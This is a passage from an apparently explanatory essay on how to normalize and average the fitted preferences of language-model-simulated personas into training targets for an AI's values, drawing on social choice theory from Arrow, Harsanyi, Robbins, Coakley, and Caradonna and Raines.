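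The objection depends on setting the scale separately for each decision. *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively prefers this approach, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues oppose it in their earlier paper. If the developer sets the scale once over all four results, each persona's loss of 3 counts three times as much as a gain of 1, and y wins both decisions.

Another criticism is that statistical scales ignore what the preferences are about. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes comparing theories through the values they share. His example is a person who is sure that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty does too. If the two theories agree completely about pleasure, a unit of pleasure can serve as their common unit.

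Variance normalization can give two personas different influence over something they value equally. Suppose one persona cares only about health, while another cares about health in exactly the same way and equally about beauty. If health and beauty vary independently across the list, the second persona's standard deviation is 41% larger, so each improvement in health counts for 29% less after normalization, only because that persona also cares about beauty. Someone committed to equal say would accept that a persona with more concerns has less influence over each. But if the developer knows that the two personas value health equally, variance normalization discards that knowledge.

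### When the spread is mostly error

Like range normalization, variance normalization gives a full say to a persona that cares little about anything. A persona with no preferences at all would have a standard deviation of zero, and MacAskill and colleagues, like Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, leave that persona's utilities unscaled to avoid dividing by zero. But this exception almost never applies, because random variation in the answers makes the fitted utilities differ slightly. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then turns these random differences into strong preferences.

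With the default number of comparisons, each of 373 outcomes appears in about 34 pairs and so in about 680 answers. If the persona is nearly indifferent and the fit fixes its noise at 1, we estimate that the error in each fitted utility has a standard deviation of about 0.05, or about 0.10 with a quarter of the answers. The table shows how much of the variance in the normalized utilities is error.

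| Persona's true standard deviation | Error share, full set of answers | Error share, a quarter of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 6% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A persona in the third row would choose the better of two typical outcomes only about 52% of the time. Personas this undecided may be rare, but a short profile combined with a strong habit of answering A could produce one.

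Averaging many personas partly cancels their independent errors, but not the errors they share. If a profile contains little information relevant to a question, the language model may fall back on its own mild preferences. Suppose this happens to 20 personas on a panel of 100. Their weak preferences would have little effect on a raw average, but normalization could give the model's own preferences a fifth of the panel's say, even though the panel was supposed to replace the model's values.

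The simplest remedy is to set a minimum spread, such as 0.2, and divide each persona's utilities by their standard deviation or by that floor, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.2, a persona with a fitted standard deviation of 0.1 gets half the usual say. However, choice noise again affects the weights of personas below the floor.

Shrinkage is more gradual, pulling uncertain estimates towards the average in proportion to their unreliability. The developer has to normalize first and shrink afterwards, because dividing by the standard deviation would undo an earlier multiplication of all a persona's utilities by, say, 0.5. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate multiplies the normalized utilities by the square root of the share of variance that isn't error. With a full set of answers, this gives a persona in the third row of the table a factor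 of 0.71. A completely indifferent persona gets 0, so shrinkage extends the exception for total indifference smoothly to nearly indifferent personas.

The developer can find the error share by randomly splitting a persona's answers into two halves and fitting utilities to each half separately. Independent errors will not match between the halves, so a low correlation between the two sets of utilities indicates that they are mostly error. If the correlation is r, the reliable share of the variance in the full fit is about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of one third means half the variance is error. But the model's own preferences would appear in both halves and count as reliable. To detect these, the developer could fit utilities to the model's answers without a persona and check whether the low-spread personas' utilities all resemble them.

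Shrinkage improves accuracy but gives personas a less equal say, and the hesitant ones again lose influence. Collecting more answers from those personas reduces this trade-off. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, so a developer with a fixed budget could start with a short questionnaire for everyone and use the rest on the personas whose two halves of answers disagree most.

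## Which outcome wins, and how the list of outcomes changes it

The same set of answers can produce three different winners, depending on the choice of scale. In the invented panel below, two personas rate five outcomes, and the fit sets the noise to 1 for both. Persona 1 likes *a*, *b* and *d* and sees no value in *c* or *e*. Persona 2 wants *c* and slightly prefers *b* to the other three.

| Outcome | Utility, persona 1 | Utility, persona 2 | Total, not normalized | Total, range | Total, variance |
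|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5 | 0 | **5.0** | 1.0 | 2.18 |
| *b* | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.7 | **1.1** | 2.48 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **2.58** |
| *d* | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.96 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outcome *a* wins without normalization, *b* wins with range normalization and *c* wins with variance normalization. Range normalization divides persona 1's utilities by 5 and persona 2's by 1. Variance normalization divides them by their standard deviations, 2.29 and 0.388. Subtracting the means first would lower every variance-normalized total by 1.84 and leave the order unchanged. With two personas, each total is twice the average, so totals and averages rank the outcomes the same way.

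### The ratio that picks the winner

The winner depends only on r, persona 2's scale factor divided by persona 1's. Measured in persona 1's units, *a* scores 5, *b* scores 4.5 + 0.2r and *c* scores r. So *a* wins when r is below 2.5, *b* wins when r is between 2.5 and 5.625, and *c* wins when r is above 5.625.

Each normalization rule uses its own measure of spread and sets r to persona 1's spread divided by persona 2's. The table includes the less common rules from the earlier sections.

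| Rule | Spread, persona 1 | Spread, persona 2 | r | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | – | – | 1.00 | *a* |
| Mean to best (Sepielli) | 2.20 | 0.76 | 2.89 | *b* |
| Range | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | *b* |
| Standard deviation | 2.29 | 0.388 | 5.91 | *c* |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.90 | 0.44 | 6.59 | *c* |
| Mean absolute deviation from median | 1.90 | 0.24 | 7.92 | *c* |
| Worst to mean (Sen) | 2.80 | 0.24 | 11.67 | *c* |

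Like the single-issue personas in the last section, Persona 2 gets nearly all its utility from one outcome. Most measures of spread other than the range are therefore small for it, which makes its scale factor large. The exception is the gap between the mean and best utilities, which is widest for a persona with one clear favourite.

Variance normalization puts r only 5% above the point where *c* overtakes *b*, so overestimating persona 2's standard deviation by slightly more than 5% would make *b* win. The value of 1 in the top row depends on the personas' noise. If persona 2 answered with a third of the noise, its fitted utilities would triple, r would be 3, and *b* would win without normalization. With a sixth of the noise, *c* would win.

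No value of r makes *d* or *e* win. Persona 1 likes *b* as much as *d*, and persona 2 likes *b* more. Both personas like *a* at least as much as *e*, and persona 1 likes *a* much more.

A compromise can also fail to win on any scale, even when no single outcome is better for every persona. If *b* were worth only 0.05 to persona 2, it would overtake *a* at r = 10, but *c* would already have passed *b* at r = 4.74. A lottery with a 91% chance of *a* and a 9% chance of *c* would have an expected utility of 4.55 for persona 1 and 0.09 for persona 2, so both would prefer it to this weaker *b*. An outcome can never have the highest average if some lottery over the others is better for every persona. A developer can therefore rule out some outcomes before choosing a scale.

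### When normalization makes no difference

An outcome that is every persona's favourite always wins, because scale factors can't reverse a preference that no persona opposes. In the example, every rule puts *b* above *d*.

Normalization also changes nothing when the personas' utilities already have equal spreads by the measure being used. If every persona's utilities have a range of 4, dividing them all by 4 leaves the ranking of outcomes the same. Variance normalization could still change the result, because utilities with equal ranges can have different standard deviations. All the rules agree with the raw average if each persona has the same set of numbers in a different order, such as 0, 1 and 3 for one persona and 3, 0 and 1 for another. If the second persona's numbers were doubled to 6, 0 and 2, the normalization rules would still agree with each other but could disagree with the raw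 average.

With a large panel, unequal spreads matter only if they go together with opinions. For any two outcomes x and y, the gap between their averages after scaling is

M(x) − M(y) = (average scale factor) × (average unscaled gap) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the personas with larger scale factors tend to favour x, and negative if they tend to favour y. If scale factors are unrelated to opinions about x and y, the covariance is close to zero on a large panel, and scaling preserves the order.

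If 60 of 100 personas prefer x by 1 and the other 40 prefer y by 1, the average gap is 0.2 in favour of x. If normalization doubles the utilities of half the personas in each group, the gap grows to 0.3. If it doubles only the utilities of the 40 who prefer y, y wins by 0.2. A developer can check whether the choice of rule matters for a particular pair of outcomes by computing the covariance between the personas' scaling factors and their utility gaps under each rule.

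### Adding outcomes that nobody wants

Adding an outcome to the list can change which one wins, even if the new outcome can't win itself. An outcome *f*, worth −3 to persona 1 and 0 to persona 2, has no chance of winning because persona 1 likes it least and persona 2 likes no outcome less. But adding *f* widens persona 1's range from 5 to 8, while persona 2's stays at 1. Range normalization then sets r to 8, and the winner changes from *b* to *c*. The new totals are 1.38 for *c*, 1.14 for *b* and 1.00 for *a*.

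Both personas' original utilities for *b* and *c* are unchanged, but Persona 1 has less influence over the choice between them because the list now includes an outcome it strongly dislikes. The differences between its utilities for the original five outcomes now count for 38% less in the average.

Under variance normalization, *c* still wins when we add *f*, but adding a paraphrase can change the winner. If we instead add a reworded version of *c* that both personas value exactly as they value the original, persona 2 has two outcomes at 1, so its standard deviation rises to 0.453 and its scale factor falls by 14%. Persona 1's scale factor falls by only 2%. The ratio between the two factors drops to 5.16, and *b* wins by 2.36 to 2.21.

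| List | r, range | Winner | r, variance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *e* | 5.00 | *b* | 5.91 | *c* |
| *a* to *e*, and *f* | 8.00 | *c* | 8.24 | *c* |
| *a* to *e*, and a paraphrase of *c* | 5.00 | *b* | 5.16 | *b* |

Persona 2 fully supports both versions of *c*, but each unit of that support counts for less. This differs from an election, where two similar candidates can lose by splitting their supporters' votes. Paraphrasing any of the other four outcomes leaves *c* in first place.

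Raw averages are the same with all three lists because choice noise sets their unit. A developer who doesn't normalize therefore avoids dependence on the list, but each persona's weight then depends on how consistently it answers.

Adding one outcome changes the standard deviation less when the list is long. On a list of 373, adding a paraphrase of an outcome two standard deviations above a persona's mean reduces that persona's weight by 0.4%. Adding forty paraphrases reduces it by 11%. A list could end up with this kind of repetition by accident if its author describes many versions of one policy and only one of another.

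If a persona's utilities span six standard deviations and a new outcome falls two standard deviations below its previous worst, the range grows to eight and range normalization cuts the persona's weight by a quarter.

Whoever writes the list of outcomes could also exploit these effects. They could weaken a group of personas under range normalization by adding an outcome that the group dreads and everyone else barely minds, even if the AI could never bring it about. Under variance normalization, they could weaken the group by adding many versions of the outcomes it cares about most. In both cases, every persona would still answer honestly and the fitted utilities would be correct.

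### Why a better formula can't solve this

Arrow's independence condition requires society's ranking of two outcomes to depend only on people's preferences between those two, which would rule out the reversals in the table. Strictly, the condition covers changes in people's preferences rather than additions to the list, but range normalization violates it in that form too. If *f* is on the list from the start and both personas value it at 0, *b* wins, but if persona 1 then lowers its value for *f* to −3, *c* wins.

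Familiar voting rules have the same defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with 15 voters and the Borda count, which awards four points for a first choice, three for a second, and so on. At first, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes their ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. Every voter still ranks x and z in the same order as before, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

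By Arrow's theorem, with at least three alternatives, every rule has this defect if it works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent social ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and does not simply copy one person's ranking.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities don't avoid the problem unless we can compare them between people, even though they contain more information than rankings. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) summarizes the reason, which follows from the freedom to shift and stretch each person's scale.

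If a persona prefers x to y, its utilities can be rescaled so that x has a utility of 1 and y has a utility of 0, by subtracting its utility for y from all of them and then dividing by the gap between x and y. This works whether the original gap was 0.1 or 100. If the rule may consider only x and y, and rescaling one persona must not affect the result, then the rule can use only which outcome each persona prefers, not how strongly, so Arrow's original theorem applies.

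Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a related impossibility in 1977, and Aanund Hylland later strengthened it. In their version, society's preferences are also represented by a utility function with an arbitrary zero point and unit, as in the mean-utility target. So the problem remains when we want society's strengths of preference as well as its ranking.

This leaves two ways to use intensity. A rule can set each persona's unit by comparing x and y with other outcomes, as normalization does, but then those other outcomes can affect the result. Or it can take the unit from somewhere else, such as choice noise or a judgement about how much each person has at stake. As Caradonna and Raines point out, earlier work in welfare economics obtained consistent rules by assuming that utilities were comparable, and critics said it was unclear when this assumption was justified.

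### Whether independence is worth keeping

A developer can also reply that independence is an unreasonable requirement. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls imposing it on ethical methods of combining preferences an unfortunate idea, which he blames on logical positivism's influence on economics. His example of the sick child supports this view, because the child's stake shows only in comparisons with other outcomes.

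According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow gave a practical defence in 1963 of ignoring unavailable alternatives. He argued that welfare judgements should rest on observable behaviour, and that we can't observe preferences between alternatives that aren't available to society. This argument has little force for a panel of personas, because a developer can ask them about any state of the world that can be put into words, and their choices are equally hypothetical whether or not that state is achievable.

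Even for real voters, the argument doesn't support the whole condition. The encyclopedia describes an objection by Gerry Mackie that uses the 2000 US presidential election. Independence requires a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right because he wasn't a candidate. But it also requires the comparison to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as easy to observe as Bush's or Gore's.

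Manipulation is a more serious concern. Iain McLean argues that voting methods should satisfy independence because those that don't are open to gross manipulation. In the Borda example, the voter who changed the result might have wanted x to beat z and misreported the rest of the ranking. Personas have no obvious reason to do this, since their prompts needn't mention that their answers will be averaged. But whoever writes the list of outcomes could have a reason to manipulate it, and could do so even if every persona answered truthfully.

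### Scaling to the menu or to everything possible

If we give up independence, we still have to decide which outcomes may influence a persona's scale. Peitler and Schlag separate two requirements that Arrow combined. They call the alternatives society can choose between now the "menu", and assume the menu is part of a larger set of possible alternatives.

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of the menu to ignore people's preferences about anything outside it.
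- Menu independence requires that removing an alternative from the menu leave the ranking of the others unchanged.

Peitler and Schlag also want society's choices between lotteries to be consistent, society to respect preferences that nobody opposes, and the ranking to stay the same if two people swap preferences. No rule can meet all five requirements, but they show that slightly weakening either menu independence or independence of irrelevant alternatives leaves exactly one rule.

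Both weakenings concern comparable alternatives. An alternative is comparable if each person values it the same as some lottery over the others, as with the redundant alternatives described earlier. The lottery can be different for each person. A paraphrase of *c* is comparable to the original list, because each persona values it exactly as much as *c*. The outcome *f* isn't comparable, because persona 1 considers it worse than any lottery over *a* to *e*.

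**Theorem 1.** If we keep independence of irrelevant alternatives but require menu independence only when comparable alternatives are removed, the only remaining rule is relative utilitarianism, with each person's utility scale set over the menu.

Theorem 2 keeps menu independence but lets preferences outside the menu matter, except for changes of mind about comparable alternatives. The only remaining rule is relative utilitarianism with each person's scale set over all possible alternatives.

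In the example panel, the winner can change from *b* to *c* under Theorem 1 when *f* joins the menu. Under Theorem 2, *c* wins whenever *f* is possible, whether or not it is on the menu. Under both theorems, the paraphrase of *c* cannot change the winner, which rules out variance normalization. The theorems apply to utilities that predict choices between lotteries, as do the earlier results on relative utilitarianism. For a panel of 100, other rules also meet the conditions if there are 200 or fewer possible alternatives.

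Peitler and Schlag use a pricing example to show how much the scale can matter. A company with no production costs sells one product to equal numbers of students and adults. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. The table shows the surplus under each pricing scheme and compares the schemes on three scales. The last row applies the rule from Theorem 1 to the same figures.

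| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total in dollars | $71,250 | **$82,500** |
| Total, scaled to all possible prices | **0.50** | 0.39 |
| Total, scaled to the two schemes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One price gives the higher dollar total because the adults gain more money than the students lose. At a price of zero, the students would have a surplus of $40,000 and the adults $245,000. If each group's scale runs up to its own amount, one price lowers the students' score by 0.19 and raises the adults' by only 0.08, so separate prices win. If the scales cover only the two schemes, each group's favourite scores 1 and its other option scores 0, so the schemes tie. As with the personas, the result changes even though everyone's preferences stay the same.

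The appropriate rule depends on the purpose. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu scale for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together. They also recommend it when we know nothing about preferences outside the menu, or when the setting puts no natural limits on people's utilities. For policymaking, they prefer the scale based on all possible alternatives, because policymakers often consider one proposal after another and their decisions should be consistent over time. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

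An AI that makes many decisions with one set of values is more like the policymaker. But someone can always imagine a worse catastrophe, so a developer who adopts the rule from Theorem 2 must choose which catastrophes count as possible, and that choice affects the personas' weights. Fixing the list of outcomes before collecting any answers would at least stop the developer from adjusting it to get a preferred result. The developer could also repeat the calculation with random parts of the list left out and report how often the winner changes.

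### Cycles from separate scales

Rescaling utilities for each decision avoids the need for a complete list of outcomes, but it can make the AI's choices inconsistent. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this for every rule that uses only the statistical properties of the utilities in the current decision. Its example uses moral theories, but it works equally well with ten personas of three types.

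| Outcome | Four personas | Three personas | Three personas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

With only two outcomes, every such normalization rule makes the utility gap between them the same size for every persona, so the majority wins. Seven of the ten personas prefer y to x, seven prefer z to y, and six prefer x to z. An AI that follows these majority preferences would exchange x for y, y for z, and z for x, ending up where it started. If it lost a little with each exchange, it would be worse off after every cycle.

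A single scale for all three outcomes prevents this. Every persona's range is 2, so normalization doesn't change the ranking of the totals, which is z, then y, then x. A majority of six personas still prefers x to z, but only by 1 each, while four prefer z to x by 2 each.

In the two-persona panel, separate scales would make *a*, *b* and *c* tie in every pairwise choice, because the personas disagree about every pair.

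Broad normalization, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, sets one scale for all decisions. In their version for the range, we find the gap between the best and worst outcomes in each decision that might arise, and average these gaps, weighted by how likely each decision is. We then divide utilities by this average rather than by the gap between the best and worst outcomes across all decisions.

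This makes a persona's weight depend on which decisions the AI will face. If the AI always chooses from all five original outcomes, the average ranges are 5 and 1, and *b* wins. If it always chooses between two of them picked at random, the average range is the mean absolute difference between outcomes, which makes r equal to 6.59, so *c* wins. If the original five are always available and *f* is only sometimes available, *b* wins until *f* is available in about 21% of decisions.

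Probabilities also limit the effect of rare catastrophes. An outcome that appears in one decision in a thousand would have to be extremely bad to change a persona's average range much, but it can dominate the range of a fixed list. For variance normalization, the probabilities can serve as the option sizes that MacAskill and colleagues propose. If *c* and its paraphrase split the weight that *c* had alone, *c* wins again.

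The probabilities are hard to know. A decision-maker's current beliefs about which options will arise change with experience, so a scale based on them would change too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the person would have assigned before learning anything about the world. They accept that people will often have very little idea where an option falls on such a scale, and they say they aim to describe the correct choice rather than provide a method for making it.

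One practical option for a developer is to estimate the probabilities from the decisions the AI is likely to face after release, then keep them fixed. Whoever makes the estimate would still have some influence, but the estimate would at least be about something others can check.

### From averages to training targets

After choosing a scale and a list, the developer still has to convert the averages into choice probabilities for training. With the bell curve from the Thurstonian model, the target probability of choosing x over y is

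P(x ≻ y) = Φ( k × (M(x) − M(y)) )

The developer has to set one more scale, the multiplier k, which determines how firmly the AI should prefer the higher-ranked outcome. Under range normalization of the original list, the average is 0.55 for *b*, 0.50 for *a* and 0 for *e*.

| Multiplier | Choosing *b* over *a* (gap 0.05) | Choosing *b* over *e* (gap 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 56% | 95% |
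| 10 | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Using a multiplier of 1 after normalization has a large effect on how decisive the target is. An AI trained to these probabilities would choose *e*, which neither persona values at all, over *b* in 29% of cases. With the same multiplier, the AI would choose its top outcome over *e* 99% of the time under the raw averages and 90% of the time under the variance-normalized averages. If a developer trained three models, one with each rule, and used the same multiplier for all of them, some of the differences between the models would come from how decisive the targets were rather than whose preferences they favoured.

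Large panels make the problem worse, because opposing preferences partly cancel. If 100 personas had unrelated utilities, each with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged utilities would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. With a multiplier of 1, the target for a typical pair of outcomes would be about 54%.

A low multiplier also weakens the training signal if the developer uses the same penalty as Mazeika and colleagues. Suppose a model chooses *a* and *b* equally often. If the target is 52%, this adds about 0.0008 to the penalty for that question, compared with 0.075 if the target is 69%, as it is with a multiplier of 10. The larger penalty is about 95 times the smaller one, so training is much more likely to correct the model.

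With a very high multiplier, every target is close to 0% or 100%, so a slight advantage for *b* over *a* produces nearly the same target as a huge advantage for *b* over *e*. The averages still reflect how strongly each persona feels, but the AI trained on these targets learns the ranking and almost nothing about the sizes of the gaps.

There are at least two ways to set the multiplier between these extremes. One is to restore the panel's typical spread from before normalization. The two personas' original ranges were 5 and 1, so the multiplier would be their average, 3. Since choice noise set the original spreads, this makes the AI about as decisive as the personas were, but the noise still doesn't affect their relative weights.

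The developer could instead imagine that every persona draws a value for each outcome, as in the Thurstonian model, and that the AI chooses the outcome with the higher average draw. Averaging shrinks independent noise, so if the utility gaps of 100 personas each have noise of 1, the average gap has noise of 0.1, which corresponds to a multiplier of 10. After range normalization, we also have to rescale the noise. In the panel of two, the noise becomes 0.2 for persona 1 and stays at 1 for persona 2, so the multiplier is 1.96 and the target for *b* over *a* is 54%.

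Under this second method, the AI becomes more decisive as the panel grows. With 10,000 personas and noise of 1, the multiplier would be 100, and a gap of 0.05 would produce a near-certain choice. That makes sense if the only uncertainty comes from the personas' inconsistent answers, but less sense when the order of the two outcomes also depends on how utilities are scaled and which outcomes are listed. For example, *b* beats *a* under range normalization, but *a* beats *b* without normalization. A developer who can't justify one rule over the other could set the target for such pairs near 50%, and keep high targets for pairs like *b* and *e*, which every rule ranks the same way.

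## What would make intensities comparable between personas

The right scale depends on what the average is for. A developer may want every persona to have an equal say in the AI's values, or may want the AI to favour whatever does the most good overall. The second aim requires adding up what the people behind the personas would gain and lose.

A referendum on the state budget gives an equal say to the dialysis patient who would lose her clinic and the man who would like a new licence plate, whatever they have at stake. A developer who normalizes for the same reason only has to defend a definition of equal say. Adding up gains is meaningful only if there is a fact about whether the patient's loss is larger than the man's gain, and roughly by how much.

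People make such comparisons all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines giving a spare Mozart concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. This means comparing differences in utility (how much each friend would gain) rather than levels (how well off each friend is). Averaging needs only differences, because adding a constant to a persona's utilities never changes how the average ranks the options. A rule that puts the worst-off person first, as John Rawls's theory of justice does, needs levels.

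### Robbins's challenge

Robbins (1932) gave the classic denial that anyone can observe such facts in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He was criticizing an argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one person can value successive pounds less and less, but he thought no observation could support comparing two people's satisfactions.

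Robbins argued that if two economists dispute whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction. Robbins concluded that these comparisons are value judgements. Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he was happy to accept this as a convenient convention. But he thought we could not disprove someone's claim that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one.

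In a 1938 comment reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Lionel Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod very slender. That is plausible when both sides adopt the same convention anyway, but less so for a panel of personas, because "equal capacity" could mean that their utilities have equal ranges or equal standard deviations, and the two can favour different outcomes.

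### Harsanyi's observer

In his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi thought that utilities could be compared between people, though he conceded that the simple idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived its critics. People get different amounts of satisfaction from the same resources because their genes, education and experiences differ. If psychological laws govern these effects, a single function V(A, R) gives the utility of anyone with resources A and personal traits R. To judge how much the clinic matters to the patient, an observer must imagine having her tastes as well as her illness.

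Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V and have to use our own rough estimates. He expected significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He thought critics had exaggerated the difficulty of judging ordinary pleasures and calamities, though he allowed that we may be unable to judge some cases. For example, if a group claims to get great enjoyment from a very obscure form of abstract art, an outsider may never know whether they are deceiving themselves.

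This account is incomplete because people's choices don't determine the function's unit, even if one function covers everyone. If V correctly predicts what every kind of person would choose, then multiplying its values by ten for everyone who is left-handed gives another single function of resources and traits that predicts exactly the same choices. To prefer one version to the other, the observer has to judge whether a loss would be worse to suffer as one person or as another, and Robbins would ask what makes that judgement correct.

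### Comparison as a problem of evidence

Coakley (2015) replies in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* that we need justified beliefs, not certainty. In his main example, ten students each cut one piece of red string and one of blue, and we learn only which of each student's pieces is longer. For seven students, it is the red one. We are then justified in believing that the red pieces are longer in total. One student may have cut more string than all the others combined, but without evidence of who that is, we have no reason to give anyone's report extra weight.

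He applies the same reasoning to welfare. When we know only how each person ranks the options, his rule gives an option one point each time someone ranks it above another option and subtracts one each time someone ranks it below another. This is equivalent to the Borda count. In the earlier panel of two personas, the Borda scores are 3 for *b*, 2 for *a* and 1 for *c*, so the compromise wins without any utility scale.

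Coakley also gives a new reason to reject Arrow's independence condition. Suppose you are more confident that A's welfare exceeds B's than that it exceeds C's. You then learn that each person is as well off in B as in C. You should now be equally confident in both comparisons. But under independence, this information is irrelevant to both, so your confidence in them would remain unequal.

Without independence, the result depends on which options are listed. In one of Coakley's examples, a king could take all of a peasant's property, take half of it, or take three quarters and dig turnips for a week. The king hates digging, so he ranks these options in the order given. The peasant ranks taking half first and taking everything last. From these rankings alone, the rule puts taking everything above taking three quarters. Coakley calls this absurd and blames the choice of options, which he thinks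 should include everything we have evidence about. He also warns that a slaveholder's preference for keeping a slave and the slave's preference for freedom cancel out only if we ignore everything else we know about slavery. Range normalization makes the same mistake when it discards what we know from the dialysis patient's profile.

The string analogy works less well for fitted utilities. Treating every persona alike could mean expecting them all to have the same range, or the same standard deviation. Neither assumption favours any persona in advance, but equal ranges make *b* win in the two-persona panel, while equal standard deviations make *c* win. A similar puzzle in statistics involves a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. If every side length is equally likely, the volumes are not equally likely, so having no information doesn't determine which starting assumption to use. Coakley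 says that the puzzle doesn't arise for welfare because welfare is a single quantity, but a persona's spread can be measured in several ways.

Coakley suggests that there may be no hidden amounts of welfare, only facts about how each person's options compare. The overall good would then be whatever we would be justified in believing it to be if we had all those facts, and there could be no utility monster. This view depends on equal weighting, which Coakley allows to rest on the moral principle that everyone deserves equal concern. On that basis, adding up gains is hard to distinguish from giving everyone an equal say.

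### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines ask what it would mean for two utilities to be in the same unit, starting with money. Suppose each person's utility is the number of dollars they have plus an amount that depends on their other goods. Another $10 then adds 10 to anyone's utility, whatever else they own, and a gap of 10 between two outcomes is worth $10 to everyone.

Things other than dollars can serve the same purpose. We need a way of adding t units to any state of society, such that adding 2 and then 3 is the same as adding 5. This way of adding is a unit for a person's utility function if adding t always raises that person's utility by exactly t. Caradonna and Raines call a group's utilities comparable if one such unit works for everybody. The unit is objective in the sense that we can describe the changes without mentioning anyone's preferences.

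If a planner uses only the comparisons that a common unit allows and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, including independence, the planner provably must add up the utilities. The unit is compatible with independence because it doesn't come from comparing the two options being ranked with the rest of a list. But everyone has to regard more of the unit as better, so a group has no common unit if, in some state, no change would please everyone.

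More often, there are several. For lotteries over sums of money, Caradonna and Raines show that some familiar welfare rules differ only in their unit:

| What counts as adding the unit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Moving a fixed amount of probability from the smallest prize to the largest | Relative utilitarianism |
| Moving probability between prizes in another way that everyone likes | A weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem |
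| Raising the chances of all prizes except the smallest by the same proportion | The Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome |

The choice of unit can change which option wins. Suppose x gives two people gains of 0.9 and 0.2 over the worst outcome, while y gives them 0.5 each. Relative utilitarianism adds the gains and picks x, by 1.1 to 1.0. The Nash rule multiplies them and picks y, by 0.25 to 0.18. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between the units requires some other basis. They also prove that these units and their mixtures are the only ones possible when people's preferences are varied enough. For lotteries over 373 outcomes, that much variety would require at least 373 suitably different personas.

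Their theory assumes a continuous space of outcomes, in which we can always take a smaller step, and utilities that vary smoothly across it. A list of sentences has no such steps, since we can't add a hundredth of a unit to "You receive a kayak". Lotteries over the list would fill the gaps, but then the personas' utilities would have to predict choices between lotteries, which Thurstonian utilities may not do. The link with relative utilitarianism also requires everyone to agree on which prize is best and which is worst, so it fails when personas have different favourites.

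A panel could still have a common unit. Presumably every persona would like to move 1% of probability from an asteroid impact to "nothing changes", or from "nothing changes" to "you receive $100". Suppose the gap in lottery utility between the asteroid impact and "nothing changes" is 8 for persona 1 and 4 for persona 2, and the gap between "nothing changes" and receiving $100 is 0.2 for persona 1 and 0.4 for persona 2. Persona 2's scale factor is then twice persona 1's if the asteroid gap is the unit, but half persona 1's if the $100 gap is.

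A common unit lets a planner weigh one person's gain against another's without inconsistency, but Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel. One unit may still be worth more to one person than to the other, so a common unit resolves only part of Robbins's challenge.

### One model as the judge

Preference intensities may be comparable between simulated personas in a way they aren't between real people, because one language model plays every persona. Like Harsanyi's observer, the model has a rough estimate of how much each outcome would matter to someone with each set of traits. If it makes all these estimates on one scale, perhaps we can average the fitted utilities without rescaling them. A shared scale would also justify using choice noise as the unit without appealing to just-noticeable differences.

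The argument needs three things to be true:

- The model estimates how much outcomes matter on one scale for all profiles, and doesn't just work out which outcome each person would choose.
- It converts differences on that scale into answer probabilities in the same way for every persona.
- Its estimates of how much people care are roughly right.

The first is possible, because people write about how strongly they feel as well as what they choose, and a model trained on their writing may have learned both. But in the usual questions each persona compares only its own outcomes, so the model doesn't have to use that knowledge across profiles. Similarly, if an examiner reads every student's essays but ranks each student's essays only against one another, the rankings don't show whether Ann's best essay is better than Ben's.

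The second fails if a prompt changes how decisively a persona answers as well as what it values. A model playing a blunt talk-radio host may answer everything firmly, while one playing a diplomat may hedge. The host then gets more weight because its answers are less noisy, even if the judge thinks both personas have the same amount at stake.

To test whether a persona's way of talking affects its weight, a developer could add a line to its profile that describes only how it talks, then see whether all its utilities stretch by about the same factor. The test isn't conclusive, because the model might infer that people who talk bluntly also care more. Questions with a right answer, such as which of two sums of money is larger, could provide another check, though a persona may be sure about arithmetic and hesitant about politics.

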